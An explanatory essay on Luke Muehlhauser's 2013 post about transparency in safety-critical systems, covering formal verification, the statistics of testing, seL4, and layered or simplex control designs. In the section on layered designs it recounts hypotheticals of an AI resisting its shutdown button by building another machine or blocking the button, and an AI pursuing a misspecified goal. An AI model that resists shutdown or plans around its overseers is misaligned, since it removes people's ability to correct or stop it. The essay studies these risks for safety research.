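# Luke Muehlhauser's "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems" (2013) and the assurance of AI

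## What the 2013 post says and what it rests on

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft autopilot, a pacemaker or a train's brakes, is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Before such a system goes into service, its makers have to use evidence and argument to justify the claim that it will fail no more often than a stated rate. Engineers call this assurance. Software that learns from data makes assurance harder, because people can often see what it does without being able to tell why. Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 25 August 2013, summarizes one common way of thinking about this difficulty.

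MIRI is a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep AI safe once it exceeds human ability. Muehlhauser was its executive director until 2015, when he left for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell (Krakovna, *MIRI's New Executive Director*, 2015). In January 2013 the organisation dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, and Muehlhauser (2013), in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)*, linked the new name to a shift towards technical research. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) planned to work on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning very capable AI that would reliably serve human interests. The transparency post is a literature review made up largely of quotations, and it contains no mathematics.

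Transparency here means how far engineers can understand from a system's internals why it behaves as it does. It does not mean public disclosure, so a company could keep a perfectly transparent system secret. The opposite is a black box, a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs, or one too complex to understand even when its internals are visible. Muehlhauser gives the example of the human brain. People will probably duck if someone swings a bat at their eyes, but nobody can explain in much detail how the brain produces that response. He adds that a working copy of a brain on a computer would also be mostly a black box at first, even though every bit of it would be in searchable storage.

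Muehlhauser calls the position "one common view" and admits that the field's consensus is hard to identify. He says he is summarizing the view so that he can introduce complications and open questions.

### The argument

Testers feed inputs into a black box, compare the outputs with what they wanted, and gain some confidence if the two agree. But they cannot try every input. A controller with ten sensor readings, each taking a hundred values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs. Muehlhauser's main source for this worry is Nusser's Magdeburg doctoral thesis, *Robust learning in safety-related domains* (2009). Nusser says that engineers in safety-related fields distrust neural networks, even those that score very well on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will do well on every combination of inputs. *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser,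 Otte and Hauptmann, 2008) illustrates this worry with a classifier that sorts the given cases acceptably but changes its decision arbitrarily in a region where there are no data.

If people can inspect a system's workings, they can check more than its outputs. An expert in car crashes can read a rule for firing an airbag and see that it is wrong. A designer with a good theory of the system can predict how it will fail before anyone builds it. The medical AI researcher John Fox described this in 1993 as normal practice in many branches of engineering. For some systems, engineers can attempt formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification (a precise statement of what it must do). Fox and Subrata Das wrote in 2000 that designers should ask whether their systems work and also "do they work for good reasons?" Muehlhauser treats such checks as a supplement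 to testing.

Many of the most powerful methods are among the least transparent. Nusser put neural networks and support vector machines (which separate cases by a boundary in a space of many dimensions) among the accurate methods that people find hard to interpret. Rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret but usually predict less well. Muehlhauser adds a graph by Schultz and Cronin (2003) that plots a handful of methods by transparency and "robustness", meaning usefulness across many kinds of problem and data. The most robust methods tend to be the least transparent. He concedes that the sample is tiny but asserts that the trend holds more broadly.

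Muehlhauser then says that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, and especially in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had explained the term two weeks earlier in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), which describes general intelligence as the capacity to pursue goals efficiently across many domains. People often associate it with applying what was learned in one domain to another. A team that combined the best narrow programs of the day into one system would get what he calls a "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and still not generally intelligent. As a working test of AGI, he leaned towards Nils Nilsson's, which requires a machine to be able to do the economically important jobs that people do for pay.

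This last step has the least support. Nusser's reason for strict requirements is that wrong decisions in safety-related work often cannot be corrected. Muehlhauser extends this reason to AGI with the words "especially for AGI", without citing a source. The argument for doing so is easy to reconstruct, since a system that acts in many domains and is more capable than its overseers could do damage that is wider and no easier to reverse. But Nusser's leading example was airbag control, a narrow task with a known purpose, and the post does not argue that AGI would be dangerous.

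### Three families of methods

Muehlhauser considers only three families of AI and compares how transparent each tends to be. He judges logic-based systems to be generally more transparent than machine learning and evolutionary algorithms.

The artificial neural network is the best-known opaque method in machine learning, in which computers learn from data. In an airbag controller with two crash sensors, *a* and *b*, a neural network would feed both readings into units that each compute something like tanh(1.7*a* − 0.4*b* + 0.2), multiply the results by further numbers, add them up, and fire the airbag if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts all these numbers together. Any one of them need not represent anything an engineer would recognise, such as "sensor *b* is unreliable", and in a network with thousands of units, an engineer can learn very little from the numbers about why the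 airbag fired. Kurd (2005), whom Muehlhauser quotes, describes the behaviour of such a network as "scattered across its weights and links". Muehlhauser extends the criticism to deep learning, which uses networks of many layers.

A decision tree for the same job first checks whether sensor *a* reads above its limit. If not, it does nothing. If so, it checks sensor *b*, and fires if that also reads above its limit. An engineer can read each path through the tree as a sentence and accept or reject it.

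A small Bayesian network takes slightly more work. It is a diagram of events, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each. Suppose that a crash has a probability of 0.001 in some interval, and that each sensor, independently of the other, raises an alarm in 99% of crashes and in 1% of the intervals without one. An alarm from one sensor, taken alone, then gives a crash probability of

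(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

and alarms from both give about 0.91. An engineer who wants to know why the controller ignored a single alarm can find the reason in the tables: crashes are so rare that most single alarms are false. Each number has a meaning, and engineers can compare it with crash records.

Muehlhauser takes the contrast between these methods and complicated neural networks from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he adds in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no easier to understand than a large neural network.

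Evolutionary algorithms produce candidate solutions, score them, keep the better ones, recombine and mutate these at random, and repeat. The user specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it. Melanie Mitchell, in a 1998 textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, explains that the results are hard to read because evolved programs are often long, with irrelevant pieces attached to the core that solves the problem. For example, a run meant to evolve a program that doubles a number might return *x* + *x* + 7(*x* − *x*), where the last term does nothing. The useless term is easy to spot here but would be much harder to find in a program with a few thousand terms, and Mitchell says that finding the core by hand is sometimes almost impossible. Fleming and Purshouse (2002) add a separate objection, that a partly random search doesn't guarantee a good enough result.

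In a logic-based system, people usually write the knowledge by hand, as statements with exact meanings. A prescribing program might contain three such statements: this patient is allergic to penicillins; amoxicillin is a penicillin; no patient should receive a drug from a class to which they are allergic. The program refuses amoxicillin, and a doctor can trace the refusal to those three statements. Galliers (1988) argued more generally that people can examine a theory in this form for contradictions and unintended consequences. The agents that Fox and Das designed can also pass along each piece of information with the assumptions behind it. Fox presented their method as a general way to reason and make decisions under uncertainty, so logic in this sense does not require certainty about the world.

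Some logic-based systems are also well suited to formal verification. Muehlhauser lists systems that engineers had verified in whole or in part, including flight control systems, rail control systems, pacemakers, compilers, operating system kernels and some robots. He also describes logical methods as already widely used in medicine. The post does not mention nuclear power, an obvious candidate for such a list. Most of the listed systems are conventional software, not AI. They show that proof can work on programs people wrote line by line, but they are much weaker evidence that it can work on a logic-based AI with a large store of knowledge. Muehlhauser himself quotes Fox, and Bowen and Hinchey, on how severe the limits of formal methods are.

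### What kind of evidence this is

Most of the post's technical description comes from theses and textbooks. Its arguments about safety rely heavily on Fox, who wrote about expert systems (programs that apply hand-written specialist knowledge) and gave Muehlhauser feedback on the post. According to MIRI's interview *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), Fox joined the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in 1981 and led the team behind PROforma, a formal language for describing clinical decisions. In the interview, Fox saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a clinical super-intelligence, let alone an AGI.

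The earliest source is Margaret Boden, a professor of philosophy and psychology at Sussex. In 1977 she compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms but not enough to stop them, and asked for programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that humans would stay in control. Her article *Social implications of intelligent machines* (1977), drawn from a chapter of a book of the same year, belongs to the same body of work and shows that the concern arose well before neural networks became the standard example of it.

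Very little of this is measurement. Nusser tested combinations of small, readable models on standard benchmarks and on airbag, medical and naval problems, but Muehlhauser quotes general statements from the thesis and none of its results. Rodvold, Kurd, Whitby, Fox and Boden offer expert judgement, as does Harper in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, an engineering report of 2000 that Muehlhauser lists as further reading. Harper wrote it in response to a debate on a mailing list for safety engineers, which began when one of them asked how anyone could assure a system that keeps changing itself by learning. The advice at the time for anyone facing such a project was to redesign the system without the AI, to isolate the AI behind conventional safeguards if the customer refused, and to withdraw if that was impossible.

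Judgement of this sort is decent evidence of what practitioners trusted and why, but it is harder to say whether their trust was well placed. Nobody Muehlhauser quotes compares how often transparent and opaque systems fail in service, though that comparison would bear most directly on the common view.

### The proposal and the open questions

Muehlhauser draws one practical suggestion from the common view and calls it "an opportunity for differential technological development". This is Bostrom's term for the idea that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, hastening those that reduce danger and delaying those that add to it. Muehlhauser suggests investing disproportionately in AI methods that are already transparent and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. Research of the second kind that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes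 internally is now called interpretability. Muehlhauser points to early attempts, such as extracting readable rules from networks, and calls those methods "still fairly primitive". He does not say how to divide the money between the two efforts. The division matters because the better the second effort goes, the weaker the case for giving up the power of neural networks in favour of something easier to read.

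He then raises three doubts, the first about scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is unclear whether the same holds with 100,000 of each. Muehlhauser notes that people can at least query the network for what it "believes" about some question, which they cannot always do with the logical system.

He also wonders whether these categories are the right ones. Engineers can express a probabilistic model of the world in either logic or a Bayesian network, so a system's category may be a poor guide to how well anyone can understand it. If so, ranking the categories by transparency would be much less useful, and engineers would have to judge each system individually.

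Last, Muehlhauser asks how much a good user interface could add to a system's transparency, since some of what looks like transparency may come from the screens and tools people use to inspect the system. In a footnote, he mentions Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear interface.

### Reception

Muehlhauser reposted the summary under the same title on LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to MIRI. He said he wanted to start a conversation about which parts of the common view were wrong or fitted AGI badly. One commenter asked whether transparency had become a "lost purpose", something people keep pursuing after it has stopped serving its original goal. The commenter argued that people would be unable to understand sufficiently complex systems by inspecting them, however clearly they were designed. It might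 therefore be better to verify in layers, or to choose tasks whose results are easy to check, such as sorting a list, where confirming the order is easier than producing it. Another commenter replied that formal verification already involves proving each component correct and then the combination, and that it requires access to the internals.

One commenter objected more sharply that access to source code does harm, because reviewers who read the programmers' comments and variable names come to share the programmers' beliefs and stop looking for errors. This commenter wanted two separate teams to build the system and test each other's version blind. The reply was that Muehlhauser had formal deduction in mind more than people reading code, with quicksort, a standard sorting procedure, as the example. Tests on a thousand large random lists will probably show that quicksort is fast, but rare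 inputs make it very slow, and an attacker who studies the code can construct one. The critic answered that any serious tester would have tried such inputs. That is plausible for quicksort, whose weakness is famous, but less so for a new system whose weak points nobody knows yet. Someone else asked Muehlhauser how sure he was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to serve as a Friendly AI.

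Outside that circle, the roboticist Alan Winfield quoted the post in January 2017. He argued in *Autonomous Systems and Safety* that safety engineers certify a system on the assumption that it will never change, so a system that keeps learning invalidates its certificate. A reader objected that a manufacturer could train a network, freeze it, and certify the frozen version. Winfield agreed that this dealt with the learning but said it did not solve the black box problem. He wanted regulation and standards, and expected commercial pressure against both. He cited Muehlhauser's "excellent essay" on the tension between capability and transparency.

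In a follow-up, Winfield set out the principle that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, and introduced P7001, a project of the engineering association IEEE to define testable levels of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard. The standard's idea of transparency is broader than Muehlhauser's because it covers the needs of users, lawyers and the general public as well as those of certifiers and accident investigators. The follow-up does not cite Muehlhauser, and the quotation in the earlier piece supports a case Winfield had already made on other grounds. Other citations of the post are hard to find. Later work on interpretability resembles the second half of Muehlhauser's proposal, but the resemblance alone is no evidence that he influenced it.

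## Three views on how to make an AI system safe enough to trust

Two months after the post appeared, Muehlhauser defended its central idea to people who doubted it. On 27 October 2013, he and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published an edited and paraphrased transcript. Muehlhauser talked to Steinhardt again in January 2014 and interviewed several specialists in formal verification.

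People in these conversations took three positions. One is to design a system from the start so that people can understand it. Another is to build whatever works and use statistical methods to make it safe. The third is to leave most of the system opaque but have a small, well-understood part control it. Hardly anyone held one of these positions in a pure form.

### Design for understanding from the start

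Muehlhauser compared AI to autopilot software. Autopilot engineers need guarantees about how their software will behave, so they choose a very different architecture from someone who wants to solve a problem with little design effort. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which nobody thinking about safety from the beginning would build. Some people he talked to thought AI would need fewer guarantees than engineers already want for autopilots, even though autopilots are far less powerful.

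He also compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars. Because failure is expensive, engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays disable something. Muehlhauser wanted AI developers to do all this and more. But he thought testing would be less useful for a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, because so much would change once it reached that level.

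Yudkowsky explained why such a change matters. He would trust the next item from a barrel if 1,000 items drawn at random had all been good. But a real-world attempt after 10,000 successes in simulation is not another draw from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to get smiles. After its programmers have seen 10,000 successes, the AI becomes powerful enough to make smiles directly, and it covers everything with smiley faces.

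Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional" AI, and Amodei pointed out that it would need a detailed model of what makes people smile to succeed. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiley faces perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they knew only its past behaviour. If they could have looked inside and seen what it was pursuing, they might have noticed the problem in time. His reply answers the charge that the AI is stupid, since a machine can know what people want without pursuing it, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to produce such a machine.

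His other worry was an AI that rewrites its own code. Suppose that each rewrite has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that at least one of 1,000 rewrites does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Yudkowsky wanted something like a proof at the core of self-modification, so that the risk would not build up in this way. The proofs would be about how the AI reasons, including under uncertainty, and not about the outside world, which he thought logic describes badly. He described this as a hope and said that some versions of it probably could not work.

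Gerwin Klein made a more practical case in an interview with MIRI. Klein led the team that proved the correctness of seL4, the small central part of an operating system. He thought that engineers could verify code that wasn't designed for verification, but that it would cost much more and they might find a serious flaw only after the design was "set in stone". A team that plans for verification from the beginning tends to choose designs in which it is obvious why the system works, and Klein's team found those designs more elegant and cheaper to verify. He admitted that verification can conflict with performance. He also thought that better techniques might make it realistic to verify code that wasn't designed for it in five to ten years.

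Klein had done the work he was describing, so his account is better evidence than the analogies. But seL4, like most of the verified systems in Muehlhauser's post, is conventional software, with about 10,000 lines of code. It is much less clear what designing a neural network for verification would involve.

### Build what works and make it safe statistically

Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He described a "sliding scale" in which the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can apply the results. Starting early requires the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because someone has to persuade developers of powerful AI to do so.

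Amodei's doubts began with perception. The people who build image-recognition systems do not design them for safety and cannot tell exactly what goes on inside them. An AI using such a system might misread a scene and act on the mistake, but he doubted that such an AI would necessarily be dangerous. He thought a capable AI would more likely understand the limits of its own perception module.

He then asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system in a Friendly AI if Google were selling one that was built with statistical methods, about as good as the human visual cortex, and good enough to fly a plane. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the module supplied beliefs without making decisions. He would be nervous about a module that controlled the AI's own thinking, or one that came out of a "goop of evolving programs". So he and Amodei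 held similar views on perception, but they disagreed about how much of the rest developers could build in the same way.

Steinhardt also disliked the Mars analogy. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said, so engineers can assume that nothing will disturb the rover by more than a certain amount, which they can't assume for an AI that works among people. Muehlhauser agreed, but concluded that a superintelligence would need a lot more work of the same kind. Steinhardt thought that part of this work was to stop relying entirely on formal proof. According to a summary by MIRI (2014) that all the participants approved, he believed that statistical approaches can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI.

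His best argument was that the world changes constantly, not only when an AI becomes superintelligent. A system that relies on Google's home page staying at one address fails as soon as the address changes. Anything that fragile would fail long before it became powerful, so an AI that became powerful would already cope well with change. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous AIs might fail first because they misunderstood the world.

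Yudkowsky answered by separating beliefs from goals. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. A wrong goal produces no failed predictions, so "reality doesn't bite back", as he put it. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can understand the world perfectly and still keep that goal.

This seems right, and it limits Steinhardt's argument, because an AI's ability to cope with change is evidence that its beliefs are accurate but little evidence about its goals. Steinhardt accepted that giving an AI the right goals was a real problem, but he expected developers to work on it for ordinary commercial reasons. Researchers were already building programs that inferred from an expert's driving which kinds of road the driver preferred. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had sorted the roads into kinds beforehand, and that the program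 had not come up with the idea of slipperiness by itself.

Neither side had a method that worked. Yudkowsky doubted that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence, but he had no proof technique to replace it. Steinhardt did not name a statistical technique that would still give a guarantee after the kind of change Yudkowsky feared.

Steinhardt also did not want to leave safety until the end. In the January conversation, which MIRI (2014) also published in edited form, he said he would steer researchers towards formally specifying desirable behaviour, developing verification that combines logic with probability, and building better tools for interpreting AI systems. He wanted to start with current systems and work up to more complex ones. Muehlhauser objected that nobody could test a self-improving AGI, turn it off, adjust it and test it again. Steinhardt still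 thought it was best to start with the easier problems, though he conceded that the harder ones might need an entirely different kind of work.

### Put a small, well-understood part in charge

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, explained in MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* how engineers can build an autonomous system in layers to avoid having to verify all of it. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine. Its lower layers handle the cameras, the wheels and the route planning, and they can be as complicated as necessary. They produce two possible routes. The top layer is what Fisher calls a rational agent, a small program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, which picks one of the routes according to rules that people can read. Engineers verify only this program. They might prove, for example, that it never picks a route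 it believes to be blocked.

A proof of that kind is about what the agent believes. If the camera software fails to detect a trolley in the corridor, the robot hits it even though the theorem remains true.

Fisher answered the post's question about scale by saying that rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but methods of proof do not scale as well. He therefore wanted to keep the agent as small as possible, and hoped that 1,000 rules, or even 100, could replace a network of 100,000 nodes. Even then the proofs are hard. For example, engineers might want to prove that a robot, when asked something, has at least an 80% probability of believing that the request was made and intending to reply within 30 seconds. This requires a logic that combines probability, time, belief and intention, and researchers had not studied such combinations in much detail. Fisher thought that layered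 designs were becoming more common, but he based this on conversations with engineers.

Klein described a related design, the simplex architecture, which uses two controllers. In a drone that surveys farmland and must not cross a road, a complex controller chooses the route and flies the drone. A much simpler one runs in the background and checks only whether the drone is within safe limits, such as a minimum distance from the road. If a fault, an attack or a defect in the complex controller brings the drone too close, the simple controller takes over and lands it safely in a free spot.

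If the drone flies at 15 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop, so the simple controller has to take over at least that far from the road. Engineers can check this without knowing how the complex controller picks its routes.

Klein said that the design "doesn't work for everything". It needs a safe state to fall back on, which a drone usually has and a surgical robot halfway through an operation may not. It also works only if the complex controller doesn't resist. In October, Yudkowsky had posed the problem of an AI that has a goal, can modify itself, and still lets people press its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and stops if the input is 1. Yudkowsky replied that this was a property of the machine the AI runs on, and that a capable AI would build another machine without it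 or put a hand in front of the button. Such resistance isn't a concern with a farm drone, but it could defeat the whole design if the AI can plan around its overseers.

Muehlhauser moved towards the idea of a small core in January 2014. He told Steinhardt that an AI could use "whatever-the-hell-works" for vision and movement, along with a fairly small decision-making core that engineers had rigorously verified. His model was seL4, on top of which people can run unverified drivers and other software. He imagined a core "just a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4" in a couple of decades, possibly generated automatically from a specification. This partly continued his view from October, when he said that engineers verify certain core parts of a system and cannot verify it "against the universe". A core two or three orders of magnitude larger than seL4 would have one to ten million lines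 of code, comparable to the whole of Linux, which Klein put at a few million. Muehlhauser added that people would still have to decide what values the AI should have.

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI give a much more detailed version in their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). They argue that engineers can justify strong confidence only in components they understand almost completely. Because they don't think anyone understands machine learning that well, they trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. They contrast this with attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and testing, though they see merit in both approaches and regard them as two ends of a spectrum.

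Bloomfield and Rushby's easiest case is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance can locate the aircraft and turn it back, so the guard needs no AI. A self-driving car is much harder because its guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires AI. They describe a crash in Arizona in March 2018, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It never determined where she was heading, and a guard that relied on the same software would have had no better information.

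One alternative is an emergency brake that uses no AI, but it is crude and does not cover every kind of accident. Another is a second AI perception system, built differently from the first. If each system missed a pedestrian once in 10,000 times and their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million times. But nobody has a feasible way to show that the failures are independent, and a scene that confuses one system may well confuse the other. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use both the brake and the second AI system. The second system makes emergencies rarer, but the case for the car's safety depends on the brake.

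They do not extend this to AGI, which they consider infeasible to guard. This seriously limits the idea of a small core, because Muehlhauser wanted it for AGI.

### Where the views part

Muehlhauser gave his own account of the disagreement in MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (January 2014), where he said that AI scientists seemed to belong to at least two "cultures". People in the first build a working system by the usual methods and try to make it safe near the end. People in the second think that strong guarantees are generally possible only if safety is part of the design from the start. Most of the machine learning researchers he had spoken to seemed to him to belong to the first culture, and people who work on safety-critical systems to the second. This division fits Steinhardt only loosely.

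Vassev, a software engineer who had worked with NASA, thought each culture suited some systems, depending on how much safety matters in them. He leaned towards designing for safety from the start, but said that formal methods complement testing and cannot replace it, because engineers make mistakes when they write the requirements. Layered designs combine the two cultures, using the methods of one for most of the system and the methods of the other for the part that controls it.

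One of the two remaining disagreements is whether understanding a system, or proving something about it, can give people confidence that testing cannot provide. Klein, Bloomfield and Rushby think it can, while Steinhardt was not sure that anyone needed proof.

The other question is whether capable AI has to be opaque. Yudkowsky said in October that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei, who has since written about interpretability, called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky thought AI researchers look for algorithms that work, try to understand them afterwards, and use them anyway if understanding them proves too hard. Steinhardt thought finding working algorithms and understanding them go together, because nobody can debug a program without understanding some of it.

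## Can understanding or proof give confidence that testing cannot?

How much testing a system needs depends on how rarely it may fail. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at up to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which means no more than about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours.

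### How far testing goes

Suppose engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for *n* hours without failing. Assume that it fails at some constant rate λ per hour, and that before the test they thought every value of λ equally likely (a uniform prior). A system with rate λ survives *n* hours with probability e^(−λn), so after the test the probability density of λ is n·e^(−λn). The chance of another *m* hours without failure is then

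∫₀^∞ n·e^(−λn) · e^(−λm) dλ = n / (n + m).

If *m* equals *n*, the chance is 50%, so even a 50–50 chance of 10⁹ clean hours takes about 10⁹ hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. If *m* is ten times *n*, the chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A prior that favours low failure rates, with density proportional to 1/√λ, raises these chances to 71% and 30%, which is still poor.

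Those hours of testing also have to resemble real use. Testers must draw their cases at random from the conditions the system will meet, recognise every failure, and have reason to think the future will be like the past. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that becomes much more powerful after testing, which is an extreme case of the future being unlike the past.

Testing alone can still give confidence for modest targets, such as no more than one failure in 1,000 hours, although Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even this is demanding to do properly. The public may hold self-driving cars to a much stricter standard, even though they look like an intermediate case. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll on its roads, would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the cars may have to be 100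 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is about as strict as the standard for airliners.

Airliners do get certified, because engineers know more about them than their test results. Suppose that inspecting the design and construction justifies 95% confidence that a system has no faults at all. The remaining 5% covers a faulty system with some failure rate λ. Write *x* for the chance, e^(−λn), that this faulty system survives *n* hours of testing. After *n* clean hours, the chance of another 10*n* is

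(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

The worst value of *x* is about 0.78, which gives 96.4%. Spreading the 5% over several failure rates can only raise that figure. The chance falls over longer periods, but never below 95%, because the numerator is always at least 0.95 and the denominator is never more than 1. After the same test, the chance of ten times as many clean hours is now at least 96%, up from 9%.

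Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of reasoning to certify a system in stages. If the few aircraft in service in the first year will fly 10⁵ hours in total, 10⁴ hours of testing is enough to start, and the hours flown that year then support confidence in the next. Early passengers face a somewhat higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as the risk is always tolerable.

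Nearly all of the confidence comes from the engineers' belief, before any testing, that there was a 95% chance the system would never fail. If inspection justified only 50%, the chance of another 10*n* hours without failure could be as low as 60%. The argument is therefore only as good as the inspection, which Bloomfield and Rushby do not trust for machine learning. They suggest that an AGI posing a risk to humanity's existence might have to fail less than once in 10¹² hours, which would take 115 million years to show by testing alone, although they call such targets speculative.

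### Can inspection mislead?

In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post, the commenter who wanted two teams to test each other's programs blind was in effect disputing that 95%. If reading code makes reviewers share the programmers' mistakes, inspection raises their confidence without making the system safer. The commenter's examples were realistic. Indentation can hide a missing brace, and a function named for one calculation may also do two others, which go wrong 0.01% of the time.

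These are good reasons to distrust casual code review. But the commenter also claimed that a program that passes serious black-box testing needs no further check. The arithmetic above shows that this is wrong for very low failure rates.

The dispute over quicksort illustrates why. A simple version, which always splits the list at its first item, needs about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 if the list is already sorted. Random tests will essentially never produce a sorted list of that length, though a serious tester would try one anyway, as the critic said. But better versions choose the splitting item less naively, and their slow inputs are peculiar lists that a tester is unlikely to think of without knowing how the program works.

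Later in the exchange, the critic made the better point that nobody knows how to black-box test an abstract, novel and complex system properly. Advanced AI fits that description, which weakens the case for relying on tests.

A program that checks proofs ignores comments and variable names, so misleading ones cannot affect its result. But people still have to write and read the specification, and they can persuade each other to accept a mistake there as easily as in the code.

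### What a proof delivers

In 2009, Klein's team proved that the C code of a real program, the seL4 kernel, does what its specification requires, whatever the input. The kernel has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another.

Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that the kernel therefore cannot crash, overflow its stack or read past the end of an array. Heiser, who works on seL4-based systems at UNSW Sydney, quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of ordinary code. At that rate, seL4's 10,000 or so lines would contain about 10 to 30 bugs. A further proof covers the translation from C into machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

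The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. Years later, the team proved that seL4 enforces integrity, meaning roughly that one program cannot change another's data without permission. They worked from the specification without looking at the C code, but the result applied to the code too because they had already proved that the code follows the specification. Klein told MIRI that this proof took a twentieth of the effort of the first one, which on Heiser's figure would be six or seven months of one person's work.

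Klein compared the specification to the London Underground map, which leaves out the bends in the track but lets passengers navigate with confidence. seL4 is transparent in Muehlhauser's sense because people can reason about it from a simplified account, which the proof guarantees is true. Carefully reading the code could not provide that guarantee.

In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone running the seL4 kernel, and none succeeded. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024. This field evidence is encouraging, but a failed attack is a kind of test, and no one has calculated a failure rate from such results.

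Drawing on Rushby, Klein argued that a proof increases confidence by raising the probability that the system is free of faults, which is the 95% in the earlier calculation. A proof doesn't rule out physical failures, and a perfect program will still fail if someone drops the computer "into a volcano". How far a proof raises the probability depends on its assumptions and the properties proved.

### Where a proof stops

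The seL4 proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. They cover the kernel only when it runs on a single processor core, and they do not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. Heiser's colleagues are working on both gaps.

Two months after the transparency post, Muehlhauser wrote about this sort of limit in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. His main example was cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would be as hard as factoring a large number. The proof relied on factoring being hard, which nobody had proved. It also didn't cover attackers who could trick the system's user into decrypting a chosen message, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that this made the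 system much easier to break. Other attackers have exploited error messages or measured a computer's power consumption, which such proofs usually leave out.

Proofs can also be wrong. One published digital signature scheme came with a four-page security proof, and two years later other researchers broke the scheme and exposed an error in the proof. Muehlhauser concluded that no system is provably safe in the strongest sense, because people cannot be certain that the specification captures everything they care about or that the proof has no mistakes. He still thought that, other things being equal, a system with a proof deserved more confidence than one without. He went further for Friendly AI: "If we prove it correct, it might work", and without a proof it definitely would not. The post argues well that a proven system might work, but offers very little support for the claim that an unproven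 one would definitely fail.

Errors in proofs are now the smaller problem, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In a 2005 message that Muehlhauser's post reproduces, Yudkowsky said that if the logical system is consistent, a 10,000-step proof is as reliable as a ten-step proof. That is why he wanted proof for an AI that rewrites itself.

Checking a proof does not show that the specification is right. Johann Schumann, who worked on software reliability at NASA's Ames centre, said in MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* that a logical formula longer than five lines very probably contains a bug. For software of reasonable complexity, he expected at least as many bugs in the specification as in the code. He wanted engineers to combine proof with testing and with monitoring of the running system. He knew of no experiment comparing the safety of systems built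 with formal methods and those built in the ordinary way, and thought a fair one would be very hard to run. Without such an experiment, the case for proof rests on what proofs cover and on the judgement of people who use them.

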